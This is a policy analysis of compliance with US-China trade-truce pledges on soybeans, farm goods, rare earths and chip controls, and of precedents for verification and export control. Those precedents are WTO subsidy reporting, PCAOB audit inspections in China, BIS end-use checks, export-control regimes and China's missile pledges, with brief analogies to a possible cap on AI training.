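China is much less certain to reach 25 million tonnes in calendar 2026 than the officials' statements suggest. The Reuters count implies no more than 12.5 million tonnes by 10 September. Good (2026), in *US Soybean Sales Race Ahead as China Presses for Tariff Cuts*, reports that sales to China for the new marketing year had reached about 8.2 million tonnes by 29 October. These figures add up to 20.7 million tonnes, but the true total was probably well below that, because both include beans from the new harvest that China ordered before 10 September. Some sales to undisclosed buyers may later turn out to be Chinese, which would raise the total. To meet the target, China would probably have to buy several million tonnes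 in the last two months of the year. Exporters announced another 870,000 tonnes for China between 19 November and 1 December, according to Good (2026), in *U.S. Soybean Export Pace Holds Strong Despite Weekly Slowdown*, though these announcements cover only large sales.

Counted by marketing year, China is well ahead of schedule. Two months into the year, it had bought 8.2 million tonnes, a third of the target. Bessent and Greer may be counting this way, although Greer spoke only of an annual obligation.

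The target is modest, about 3% above what China bought in 2024/25, so China can keep the pledge by returning to its earlier level of trade. The Phase One deal, by contrast, required large increases over its baseline. Still, China charges a 13% duty on American soybeans and 3% on Brazilian ones. That gives private buyers little reason to choose the American crop, and state-owned companies made most of the early purchases. China bought about a million tonnes of American soybeans in one week in early September, about two weeks before Xi arrived in Washington. The timing suggests a political motive, but Brazil's stocks were also running low. The record is decent evidence that Beijing will direct its state companies to buy a stated amount when the cost is moderate and it wants good relations.

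### The disputed $17 billion

Bessent also said in September that China was falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods. *China's US Soybean Buying Masks Broader Farm Trade Weakness* (Good, 2026) found the same weakness in early November. The size of the shortfall depends on what China promised, which the governments disagree about.

US farm exports to China, including soybeans, fell 65.7% to $8.4 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *China commits to buy at least $17B in US agro products annually* (2026). That implies about $24.5 billion in 2024, roughly half of it soybeans. China has pledged to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year and $17 billion of other farm goods. At an illustrative price of $400 a tonne, the soybeans would cost $10 billion, which brings the two pledges to about $27 billion. That is more than three times the 2025 level but only about 10% above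 that of 2024. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the other goods, such as wheat, corn, sorghum, cotton and meat, because $17 billion is well above what China spent on them in 2024.

China has not confirmed the figure. In Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), Gabriel Wildau, an analyst at the advisory firm Teneo, suggested that this is most likely because Beijing wants its imports to look like a response to real demand rather than to an arbitrary total. Wildau thought the differences between the two accounts were minor, but by November they had become one of the main American complaints.

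The target for 2026 is also unclear, because the White House said only that it would be "prorated". If the pledge began on 17 May, when the fact sheet came out, 229 days of the year remained:

17 × 229 / 365 ≈ $10.7 billion

If the pledge began only when the promised tariff cuts took effect, on 1 December for example, the 2026 target would be $17 billion × 31 / 365, or about $1.4 billion. Good notes that the agreement gave no implementation date. An American official could therefore report a large shortfall for 2026 while a Chinese official said that the pledge had hardly begun.

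Beijing argues that its purchases depend on tariffs. AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said on 5 November that China was open to buying more American farm goods, but only if both sides carried out their agreed tariff cuts. This makes commercial sense, since the additional 10% duty encourages private importers to buy elsewhere. Beijing made this link before it fell behind on purchases. The day before the White House announced the $17 billion commitment, the ministry said that the tariff cuts would include farm goods, according to the South China Morning Post. AsiaOne adds that in 2024 China imported roughly $17 billion of the American farm goods covered by the tariff package. The matching figures may be a coincidence, but they are consistent with negotiators having discussed the purchases and the cuts together.

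The weak point in the argument is that China imposes the duty itself and could lower it on wheat or corn without waiting for Washington, if it wanted to buy more. The White House text also contains no condition about tariffs. Without a text that both governments accept, an outsider can say that the purchases are low but not that China has breached a commitment.

China did act on some farm promises that needed only a regulator's decision. According to the May fact sheet, China renewed the expired listings of more than 400 American beef plants and resumed poultry imports from states free of bird flu. As with the farm rules in the Phase One deal, China kept these promises more readily than those that required it to find buyers.

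### Rare earths

China's promise to supply rare earths is the truce's main supply pledge and the one American officials are least satisfied with. They said that China had supplied about two-thirds of the promised amount by September 2026.

China has several layers of control over rare-earth exports. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Exporters must tell the commerce ministry who the foreign customer is and how the goods will be used, and the ministry decides whether to grant a licence. On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider rules, which would have covered foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. At Busan it agreed to suspend the October rules, but the April licensing system stayed in place.

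The White House said that general licences, which let an exporter ship repeatedly to an approved customer without applying each time, would fix this. In its fact sheet, it called the change "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". China's commerce ministry said in December 2025 that it had begun approving such licences. But the ministry still chooses who gets one, so it can slow shipments without announcing a new restriction. Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a delay is deliberate or caused by slow processing or an incomplete application.

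American descriptions of the promise have become weaker over time. The Busan fact sheet referred to removing controls. The Beijing fact sheet said that China would address concerns about shortages of four metals, including yttrium and scandium, both of which the April 2025 rules cover. After the Washington summit, the White House said only that the two sides were continuing to work on the problem, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels". The Chinese ministry's account of the September talks does not mention rare earths, although it repeats a general commitment to carry out earlier agreements.

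None of these texts gives a quantity, so the figure of two-thirds is hard to interpret. If "promised" means the level of trade before April 2025, the figure shows how far shipments have recovered, but not how much of the recovery came after Busan. If shipments had been at half the old level when the leaders met, reaching two-thirds would be a third of the promised increase. If they had been at a quarter, it would be a little over half. Customs records show what leaves China, but calculating a fulfilment rate also requires a target, which Washington has not published.

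On 6 November 2026, Bessent and Greer told Vice Premier He Lifeng that China must carry out its commitments on minerals and farm goods immediately. Two weeks later, after the Shenzhen summit, Greer still wanted China to deliver more rare earths, and faster. According to EconoTimes, Greer said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests on licences. This suggests that Beijing accepts there is a problem to solve, but not that it accepts Washington's assessment of it.

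China has a better record on controls that it suspended by public order. In November 2025 it suspended a 2024 clause that barred exports to the United States of goods related to gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and ammunition. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the suspension has been extended to 27 January 2027. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China has also extended its suspension of controls on those entities. Anyone can check the date on a suspension order, but exporters still need licences in both cases, and the flow of goods depends on decisions that the ministry does not publish. A US promise to license chips to China in exchange for a limit on AI training would have the same weakness unless it named quantities and deadlines.

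### How the United States has performed

Washington made its first tariff cut on time, meeting the fact sheet's start date of 10 November 2025. It issued an executive order that halved the tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, from 20% to 10%, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One-Year Trade Deal* (2025). In February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining 10%.

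The United States also suspended the affiliates rule, which extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by those companies. The rule had helped cause the crisis before Busan. Washington issued it on 29 September 2025, during an earlier pause in the trade war, and China announced its sweeping rare-earth controls ten days later.

The newer tariff cuts have moved more slowly. On 28 September 2026 the two governments published lists of goods for tariff cuts, worth about $30 billion in each direction. *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts* (Chan and Leung, 2026) reports that China's list has 1,619 items and the American one 77 categories, and that tariffs on over 90% of the products would fall to the ordinary rates each country charges most trading partners. The Chinese ministry said that both sides would cut tariffs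 at the same time, once each had completed its domestic procedures. On 20 November Greer said that the United States had made about half of its reductions, that China had not finished its own, and that both should finish by the end of the year. If Greer is right, the United States has done more than the plan for simultaneous cuts required, but it still has about half of its reductions to make.

There has been less visible progress on the American promises that only Beijing announced. In September the Chinese ministry said it would use the new farm working group to keep pressing the United States over China's agricultural concerns, so Beijing evidently did not think Washington had resolved them. It is as hard to judge the United States' record on these promises as China's on the $17 billion.

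Chip controls have caused the most serious dispute. China complained about new US restrictions in a call in early August, according to The Star's *China voices 'serious concern' over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule with two main parts. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington considers likely routes for diverting chips illegally to China. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

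China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

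Greer answered that the measures closed loopholes and did not create a new policy. He said that chips Chinese buyers could purchase before would remain available under licence, and that the controls covered about 20 to 25 countries, not only China.

On the published terms, Greer has the better case. The American commitments in the Busan fact sheet cover particular tariffs, the affiliates rule and measures on Chinese shipping. They don't include a freeze on new export controls, and the word "consensus" is too vague to show a breach. But calling the rule a loophole closure understates the change. Chinese companies could previously rent advanced chips lawfully in many foreign data centres, and now the provider needs permission from Washington. The countries on the list are also there largely because of China. The United States suspended one rule that widened the reach of its controls and issued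 another a year later, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington complies with the wording of its pledges of restraint while looking for other ways to restrict China. American officials make much the same complaint about Chinese licences.

### Enforcement by short extensions

The truce has no court or panel to settle disputes, but either side can let it lapse. The Busan terms were to run for a year, until 10 November 2026, and in September the two governments extended them by two months, to 10 January 2027.

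US and Chinese officials have explained the short extension in different ways. Greer said in November that the two sides had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but chose two months because of concerns about compliance, and that a longer period would be possible if Washington saw progress. In September, Bessent had presented it as time to explore a bigger deal, according to Reuters' *China, U.S. agree to US$30B tariff cut, AI dialog during Xi visit* (2026). The Chinese ministry said it gave both sides room to assess how they had carried out the arrangement and gave companies a fairly stable environment. These explanations are compatible, but only under Greer's is the short extension a penalty for China.

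The logic is simple. Suppose that holding back rare earths is worth g a month to Beijing, and that losing the truce would cost it L. If Washington reviews the deal every T months, Beijing can gain up to g × T before the review. The threat to end the truce deters Beijing only when

g × T < L

Cutting T from twelve months to two reduces the possible gain to a sixth of its size. The enforcement clause in the Phase One deal never produced this kind of pressure.

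The threat is weaker in practice than in the formula. Beijing knows that ending the truce would also hurt the United States, since China could tighten rare-earth supplies further and stop buying soybeans. The Supreme Court's ruling probably also makes it harder for a president to restore the suspended tariffs quickly. A short extension can even lower L, because companies won't plan factories around a truce that may end in eight weeks, so they lose less if it does. Washington also renewed the truce in September even though it considered China's deliveries inadequate. If it keeps doing so, China may learn that partial delivery is enough.

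Beijing also uses short renewals. Its latest suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony came eight days after the American chip rule and lasts two months. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China is waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule and has kept its options for retaliation open, and that Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027. China's response was milder than in October 2025, when it answered the affiliates rule with rare-earth controls within days. The prospect of another renewal may have helped to restrain China, but so may the approaching congress, and we cannot separate their effects from one episode.

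Short renewals work best when the promised goods flow continuously and a state can make up a shortfall later. For example, China could ship rare earths next month that it held back this month. A government that finished a forbidden AI training run between two reviews could not undo it that way, although the other side could still respond by stopping chip exports.

As of early December 2026, neither government had announced an extension beyond 10 January. Greer said the decision depended heavily on "the rare earths in the volume and pace that we need", but predicted that shipments would rise and that both sides would create the conditions for an extension. He also expected to release a separate trade review before the end of the year. That review falls under Section 301, which lets the United States impose tariffs over unfair practices.

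## Promises to disclose and to admit inspectors

China's record on rare earths is hard to judge partly because its commerce ministry does not publish its licensing decisions. Disclosure pledges, which commit a state to report information or admit inspectors, are meant to remove that kind of doubt.

Governments have promised to report their subsidies and to let foreign inspectors check company audits and exported technology, with very different results. Most members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) report their subsidies late or not at all. China kept American audit inspectors out for years before admitting them in 2022, and it allowed far more American checks on exported technology after October of that year than before. In both cases, the United States had attached a penalty to refusal. Missing subsidy reports carry no such penalty, which may explain the difference.

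### Subsidy reports to the WTO

The WTO's subsidies agreement requires each member to report its *specific* subsidies, meaning those that favour particular companies, industries or regions. The report must give the amount, purpose and duration of each subsidy, in enough detail for other members to estimate its effect on trade. Reports are due by 30 June each year, but in practice members concentrate on a full report every two years. Members can report a subsidy without conceding that it breaks the rules.

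A committee of all the members reviews the reports and can question the government concerned. It has no inspectors and cannot fine governments for staying silent.

On 30 April 2026, ten months after the 2025 deadline, 100 members had still not filed, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Flags Poor Subsidy Reporting Compliance, Urges Transparency* (2026). That is roughly 60% of the WTO's 166 or so members. The European Union and its 27 states are all members but report together, so if the count of 100 treats them as one member, the share is about 72%.

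Bahamas Trade Info's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2025) reports that the committee's chair, Jungsoo Hur, called submission rates chronically low. Some governments probably cannot do much better, since a small trade ministry may have no list of the subsidies other departments pay. The WTO planned a 2026 workshop to help officials from developing and least-developed countries prepare their reports.

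Incapacity is a less convincing explanation for China. It joined the WTO in December 2001 but did not file its first report, covering 2001 to 2004, until April 2006. The second came in October 2011 and the third in October 2015. All three left out subsidies from provincial and local governments, which provide much of the support for industries such as steel. China first reported on those in 2016, almost 15 years after it joined. It has filed more regularly since then, and the argument is now about what its reports leave out. For example, the United States and others have asked about state investment funds that buy shares in chipmakers. China describes these funds as commercial investors.

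The United States and the EU have filed more regularly and more fully. American reports include programmes run by individual states, and the EU files a section for each member country. But both decide for themselves what counts as a specific subsidy, so even their long reports may omit some.

When a government fails to report a subsidy, another member can use *counter-notification*. It first raises the subsidy with that government and, if the government does not report it promptly, may report it to the committee itself. The United States did this in October 2011 for nearly 200 Chinese programmes and 50 Indian ones. China filed its second report that same month. It is very unlikely to have compiled the report in a few weeks, so the counter-notification probably did not prompt it, though earlier pressure may have helped.

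Counter-notification works only if the complaining state can find the subsidy. American officials could search for Chinese programmes in published laws and government notices. They would have had much more trouble finding a subsidy that left no public trace.

It also cannot settle a disagreement about method, as a dispute over Indian farm support showed. Separate WTO rules on agriculture limit how much a government may support the price of a crop, using this calculation:

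support = (P − R) × Q

Here P is the price the government guarantees to farmers, R is a fixed reference price from the late 1980s, and Q is the quantity of the crop eligible for the guarantee. In May 2018 the United States filed a counter-notification that put India's support at more than 70% of the value of production for rice and more than 60% for wheat, against a limit of 10%. India's own reports had shown its support within the limit.

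The two governments disagreed mainly about method rather than hidden payments. The United States counted the whole crop, while India counted only what its government had bought. If a government buys a third of the crop, counting the whole crop triples the result. India also calculated in dollars, which lowers the result because the rupee has lost much of its value since the 1980s. Parties to an AI agreement would likewise need to agree on units and method for reporting computing power before anyone could call a report false.

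### American access to Chinese audit papers

A company that sells shares in the United States must have an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals. The board's inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which record the evidence behind its opinion on the company's accounts. Auditors abroad must also register and allow these inspections.

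China resisted, and in 2009 its securities regulator issued rules that limited American access to audit documents on national security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress*. In May 2013 the two sides signed a memorandum that let the board request documents for particular investigations. The memorandum did not provide for regular inspections, and a trial inspection a few years later did not lead to any.

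The narrow text was only part of the problem. In December 2021 the board wrote that Chinese authorities had persistently taken positions "that prevent the finalization of or performance under cooperative agreements", as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (2021). By this account, China had failed to do what it had already agreed to do.

American regulators could already penalise auditors that did not cooperate. The board could cancel an auditor's registration, which would have forced its clients to find a new auditor. In January 2014 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, ordered a six-month suspension of the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding documents. The firms appealed. A year later they settled for $500,000 each, after Chinese regulators had started to hand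 over some documents.

In December 2020, Congress increased the pressure for full access by passing the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The Act requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign government is preventing complete inspections. As passed, it banned US trading in the affected companies' shares after three consecutive years of such findings. The PCAOB made its first finding, on mainland China and Hong Kong, in December 2021. By its figures, 15 audit firms there had signed audit reports for 191 companies with a combined value of about $1.9 trillion.

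On 26 August 2022 the board signed a new agreement, the Statement of Protocol, with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The board then tested it from September to November, sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong. According to PCAOB (2022), they met each of three conditions for complete access:

- The board chose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities or warning the firms.
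- Its staff saw complete working papers with no redactions, and kept the information they needed.
- They could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits they examined.

The board chose KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and examined four audits at each. Some were audits of large state-owned companies and of companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously refused to let the board inspect. The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before let audit records leave the mainland for inspection.

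China's regulator gave a different account, saying in a statement carried by Mondo Visione that the two sides drew up inspection plans "upon thorough communication". Both accounts could be true if the board picked its targets alone and discussed only dates and procedures. The two governments may also have chosen their wording because each needed to show people at home that it had not given way.

PCAOB (2023) reported serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits. In each of these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. The findings are embarrassing for the firms, but they are also evidence that China had admitted inspectors who could find problems.

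Access continued after that first round. Erica Williams, who then chaired the board, said in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (2023) that the firms inspected in 2022 and 2023 audited 99%, by market value, of the US-listed companies with mainland or Hong Kong auditors. In November 2023 the board settled cases against three firms, with penalties totalling $7.9 million. Williams said that its investigators could not have built one of the three cases without complete access to documents and witnesses.

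By 2025 the PCAOB was in its fourth year of inspections and had reported critical findings at every firm it inspected, according to *Financial Statement Auditors*, a speech by one of its board members. At the end of that year it had no adverse finding in force against any country, according to its *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Its 2026 budget kept inspections in China and Hong Kong at their existing level.

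American officials have since become less confident. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new board members would examine suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). Atkins wanted to know whether there was "robust access by competent auditors operating under our rules", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). That question covers how good the auditors are as well as whether Chinese officials let inspectors in.

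A change in who audits Chinese companies may be part of the concern. About 70 mainland companies had listed in the United States in 2025 by the time of the board member's speech, and most used auditors outside China. The shift does not break the protocol, because the board can inspect those auditors in their home countries, but it means inspections in China cover fewer of the new listings.

The inspections were continuing in autumn 2026. In October the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched one in Shanghai and met China's top securities regulator in Beijing (China Economic Review, *US top auditor visits China for inspections*, 2026). It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board since the protocol took effect. The American side repeated that it would not lower its standards in China (Caixin, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*, 2026).

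### Checks on exported American technology

Some American goods need an export licence because the buyer could use them for weapons or pass them on to someone who would. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs *end-use checks* to verify buyers' claims. Before BIS approves a licence, an official may visit the buyer to confirm that the company exists and does the work it describes. An official can also visit after shipment to check whether the equipment is at the declared address and how the company uses it.

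The United States cannot send officials into a Chinese factory without China's consent. Under an April 2004 understanding between the two countries' commerce ministries, American officials submit a request to the Chinese ministry, which arranges the visit and accompanies them. The Chinese ministry can therefore block a visit by failing to agree on a date, without formally refusing the request.

American officials say this happened often. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that former BIS officials accused the Chinese ministry of having long obstructed the checks. Kevin Kurland, a serving official, said in January 2024 that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). These accounts come only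 from the American side and do not include the number of visits BIS requested, so we cannot calculate a refusal rate from them.

On 7 October 2022, the day it also announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, the bureau set a timetable for delays. *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies* describes how it works:

| Time since the request | If the host government has still not allowed the check | Effect on the company |
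|---|---|---|
| 60 days | BIS generally starts adding the company to the Unverified List | Suppliers lose licence exemptions and face extra paperwork |
| A further 60 days | BIS adds the company to the Entity List | Suppliers need a licence for most or all American goods, and Washington often refuses it |

The company faces this consequence even if its government caused the delay, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) points out. That seems unfair, but it gives the company a reason to press its own government. BIS put 31 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that day, including Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory chips. For organisations already on the list, the second 60-day period began at once, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

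Chinese companies responded within weeks. Che reported in the South China Morning Post in November 2022 that affected companies were contacting American officials to ask for checks, and that a BIS representative was due to visit Wuhan, where Yangtze Memory is based. Kurland said that the bureau completed more than 130 checks in China in the year after it announced the policy. It also removed companies from the Unverified List once it had confirmed that they were genuine, including 27 in a single round.

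The change was not quite as sudden as these figures suggest. Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 31 Chinese Entities to Its Unverified List* (2022) reports that the October rule also removed nine Chinese entities from the Unverified List because BIS had been able to check them. China must therefore have allowed some checks before the policy began, which is hard to reconcile with Kurland's statement unless it referred to an earlier period. A listing could also hurt a company badly even before the new timetable made listings more likely. One of the nine entities removed was a plant belonging to WuXi Biologics, a drug manufacturer whose shares fell by more than a fifth in a day when the United States listed it in February 2022.

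A company could cooperate with inspectors and still be blacklisted. In December 2022, the United States added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List because it saw a risk that the company would pass American goods to other blacklisted firms, not because of a missed check. If companies expect to be blacklisted whatever the inspectors find, they have less reason to ask their government to let inspectors in.

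The checks are also limited to declared addresses. An inspector can confirm that a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but won't find equipment smuggled elsewhere.

### Whether the penalty opened the doors

Suppose that a government values keeping something secret at S, that refusing inspectors would cost it L if the other side imposed the penalty, and that the probability of this is p. It has a reason to admit inspectors when

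p × L > S

A state that fails to file a WTO report faces an expected loss close to zero. Chinese auditors and their clients had faced a large possible loss for years, but the 2015 settlement suggested that they were unlikely to incur it. The 2020 law made that loss a more likely result of non-compliance by taking much of the decision away from officials who might prefer a compromise. The BIS timetable had a similar effect for end-use checks.

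The timing fits this account. China held out for 20 months after Congress passed the audit law, and signed the protocol only after the first adverse finding had started the three-year countdown. It became more cooperative on end-use checks just after the United States imposed some of its harshest technology controls, so goodwill probably doesn't explain the change.

The threat of a penalty seems to work only on a state that still has something to lose. The same BIS policy also applied to Russia, and Kurland said that by January 2024 the bureau had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. Russia was already under near-total technology sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, so its companies had little American trade left to protect.

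The pandemic is the most obvious rival explanation for the end-use checks, since the period without them largely overlaps with China's quarantines and lockdowns. Many of the 130 checks probably took place after China dropped those restrictions in December 2022. But on 6 December, the day before Beijing announced the main relaxation, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said the bureau was already "seeing better behavior". Che's report of companies seeking out American officials dates from November. The rule probably caused the first improvement, and reopening may account for many of the later checks.

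China also had its own reasons to settle the audit dispute. Its economy was slowing, a crackdown on technology companies had frightened foreign investors, and in April 2022 its securities regulator had proposed loosening the secrecy rules that blocked inspections. A greater need for foreign capital raises L in the formula, so this need helps explain why the penalty worked. The same law might therefore have failed in a year when Chinese companies needed American investors less.

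China may also have reduced how much it would have to reveal. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The board did examine audits of some large state-owned companies that autumn, so some sensitive files were still open to inspection. But a state that can withdraw its most secret activities from an agreement will find it easier to let inspectors see the rest.

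Subsidy reports differ from the other cases in more than the lack of a penalty. Reporting a subsidy may help a rival justify tariffs on the reporting country's exports, so S could be higher too. The WTO also has to collect reports from more than a hundred governments, some with very few officials to write them, whereas the American inspectors dealt with one capable state. Comparing access in China before and after 2022 therefore gives better evidence of the effect of penalties than comparing China's audit record with the WTO's record on subsidy reports.

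The United States was always the inspector in the audit and end-use cases, so they do not show how it would behave as the host. Its conduct under the Chemical Weapons Convention gives some reason to doubt that it would cooperate fully. The 1998 US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. A partner that asked to inspect American AI data centres might face similar conditions.

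These three cases were chosen because they differ sharply, so they can't be used to estimate how often states keep disclosure pledges. Another three could all have been successes or all failures. To calculate a rate, a researcher would need a record of every request for access, including those the host ignored. The Commerce Department could supply this for the end-use checks, since it knows how many visits it requested and how long each took to arrange.

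## Export-control regimes and the 2015 cyber-theft pledge

If states agreed to cap AI training, they would have to enforce the cap mostly against companies. Export controls are the closest precedent in trade. Since 1949, groups of states have promised each other that their firms will not sell certain machines, materials and weapons parts to certain buyers.

In 2015 the United States and China each pledged not to hack foreign companies for trade secrets that would help its own firms.

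### How an export-control regime works

An *export-control regime* is a group of supplier countries that coordinate what they refuse to sell. Members agree on a list of goods, defined by technical measures such as a missile's range. Each member writes the list into its own law and requires exporters to apply for licences, which its own officials grant or refuse. Officials who refuse a licence should notify the other members, because a buyer refused in one country may try another.

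GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, describes the export-control regimes as voluntary and non-binding. They decide by consensus, so one member can block a change, and they have no explicit means of enforcing members' commitments.

| Regime | Period | What it controls | China's position | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949–1994 | Arms and advanced industrial goods | Target | Target, as part of the Soviet Union |
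| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Since 1975 | Nuclear materials and equipment | Member since 2004 | Member |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Since 1987 | Missiles, large drones and their parts | Outside, but has promised to follow the guidelines | Member |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Since 1996 | Conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses | Outside | Member |

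CoCom, the Western allies' export-control committee during the Cold War, had the strictest procedure. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception and sell a listed item to a communist country. Wassenaar replaced CoCom but dropped this veto, as the Arms Control Association points out. If one Wassenaar member refuses a sale, another can lawfully approve it, which is called *undercutting*. For certain sensitive goods, a member must tell the others within 60 days of approving a sale that one of them refused in the previous three years. Under the nuclear and missile regimes, which are stricter than Wassenaar, a member is expected to consult the country that refused a sale before approving it.

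The missile regime also has a numerical threshold. Members should almost never export a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, roughly enough to deliver a simple nuclear warhead to a neighbouring country. They have more freedom to sell less capable missiles and most parts.

### How the members have behaved

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules involved companies from two American allies. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold the Soviet Union four giant milling machines in 1981 for $17.4 million and four more in 1983 for $10.7 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, owned by the Norwegian state, supplied computers and software for the first set. The machines could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter.

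CoCom's rules barred the sale of machine tools that moved along three or more independent axes. The 1981 machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that they had two and were for a civilian electricity project. Kongsberg told Norwegian officials that its controller was for the less capable machine. Both governments approved the exports based on these descriptions.

Norway admitted the violations in early 1987 and Japan by July, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls "several months of foot-dragging". The Christian Science Monitor reported that heavy American pressure and public exposure led Japan to prosecute. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost the company more than $100 million. It also increased the penalties for later offenders, and a court convicted the firm and two executives. Norway shut down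 Kongsberg's trading company.

The military damage is less certain. The Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that American officials contradicted each other on whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. The case is still good evidence of how a government can break a promise without meaning to, since neither ministry had checked what its exporters were shipping.

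States have a mixed record on even simple reporting duties. Between 1996 and 2001, the United States did not tell the Australia Group, a fifth regime that covers chemical and biological goods, about any of 27 export refusals. About half of Wassenaar's members reported their refusals late. GAO also found that some members took as long as a year to put new list entries into national law, and that members applied the agreed controls on high-performance computers in very different ways. The State Department replied that the audit had found no shortcomings that were significant for the spread of weapons.

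Late reports matter most when members disagree about which buyers are dangerous. In 2002 congressional auditors found that the United States was the only Wassenaar member worried about China's purchases of chipmaking equipment. A Chinese chipmaker that could not buy an American machine could therefore look for a Japanese or European one. When the United States decided in 2022 to restrict this trade much further, it negotiated directly with the Netherlands and Japan, the other main suppliers.

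Some governments have also openly acted against a regime's rules, or at least against the usual reading of them. In the early 2000s Russia agreed to supply nuclear fuel to India, and the United States said this violated Russia's commitment to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1998 Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile that American officials thought exceeded the missile regime's threshold. After failing to persuade the other members to relax the rules on large drones, the United States announced in 2020 that it would treat many of these drones as less restricted items. Neither regime penalised any of these governments.

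Russia's war in Ukraine exposed the weakness of deciding by consensus. After the invasion of February 2022, most Wassenaar members stopped selling Russia advanced technology, but Russia kept its seat and its ability to block changes to the control lists, which Western officials say it has used. The deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which proposals Russia blocked. Hamamoto's *Wassenaar Arrangement Under Strain* describes how the United States, the EU and Japan have turned to national controls because the 42 participants could not agree on updates fast enough. In September 2024, for example, the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and some chip technology, and offered easier licensing to countries with equivalent rules. An AI cap set as a number of computing operations would also need updating, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability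 from the same amount of computing.

The regimes have still had some effect. GAO credits the missile regime with helping to end missile programmes in Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, South Africa and Taiwan. It does not attribute these results to the regimes alone, because governments were also using other kinds of pressure. Buyers who kept trying also had to pay more, wait longer and use older technology.

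### China's missile pledges

China sold nuclear materials and missiles widely in the 1980s. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a 1983 US intelligence estimate that the nuclear exports were mainly a way to earn foreign currency. China went on to help Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and exported missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran.

Between 1992 and 2000, China made a series of promises to stop, most of them in return for relief from US sanctions.

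| Year | What China promised | What the United States did or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | To follow the missile regime's guidelines | Lifted sanctions from 1991 over missile technology for Pakistan. Imposed new ones in August 1993 over parts for the M-11 missile, also for Pakistan |
| 1994 | Not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km | Lifted the 1993 sanctions |
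| 1996 | Not to help nuclear facilities that are outside international inspection | Had accused a Chinese state company of selling Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium |
| 2000 | Not to help any country develop missiles that can deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish export-control lists | Waived sanctions over past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. Sanctioned a Chinese company in September 2001 over new missile parts for Pakistan |

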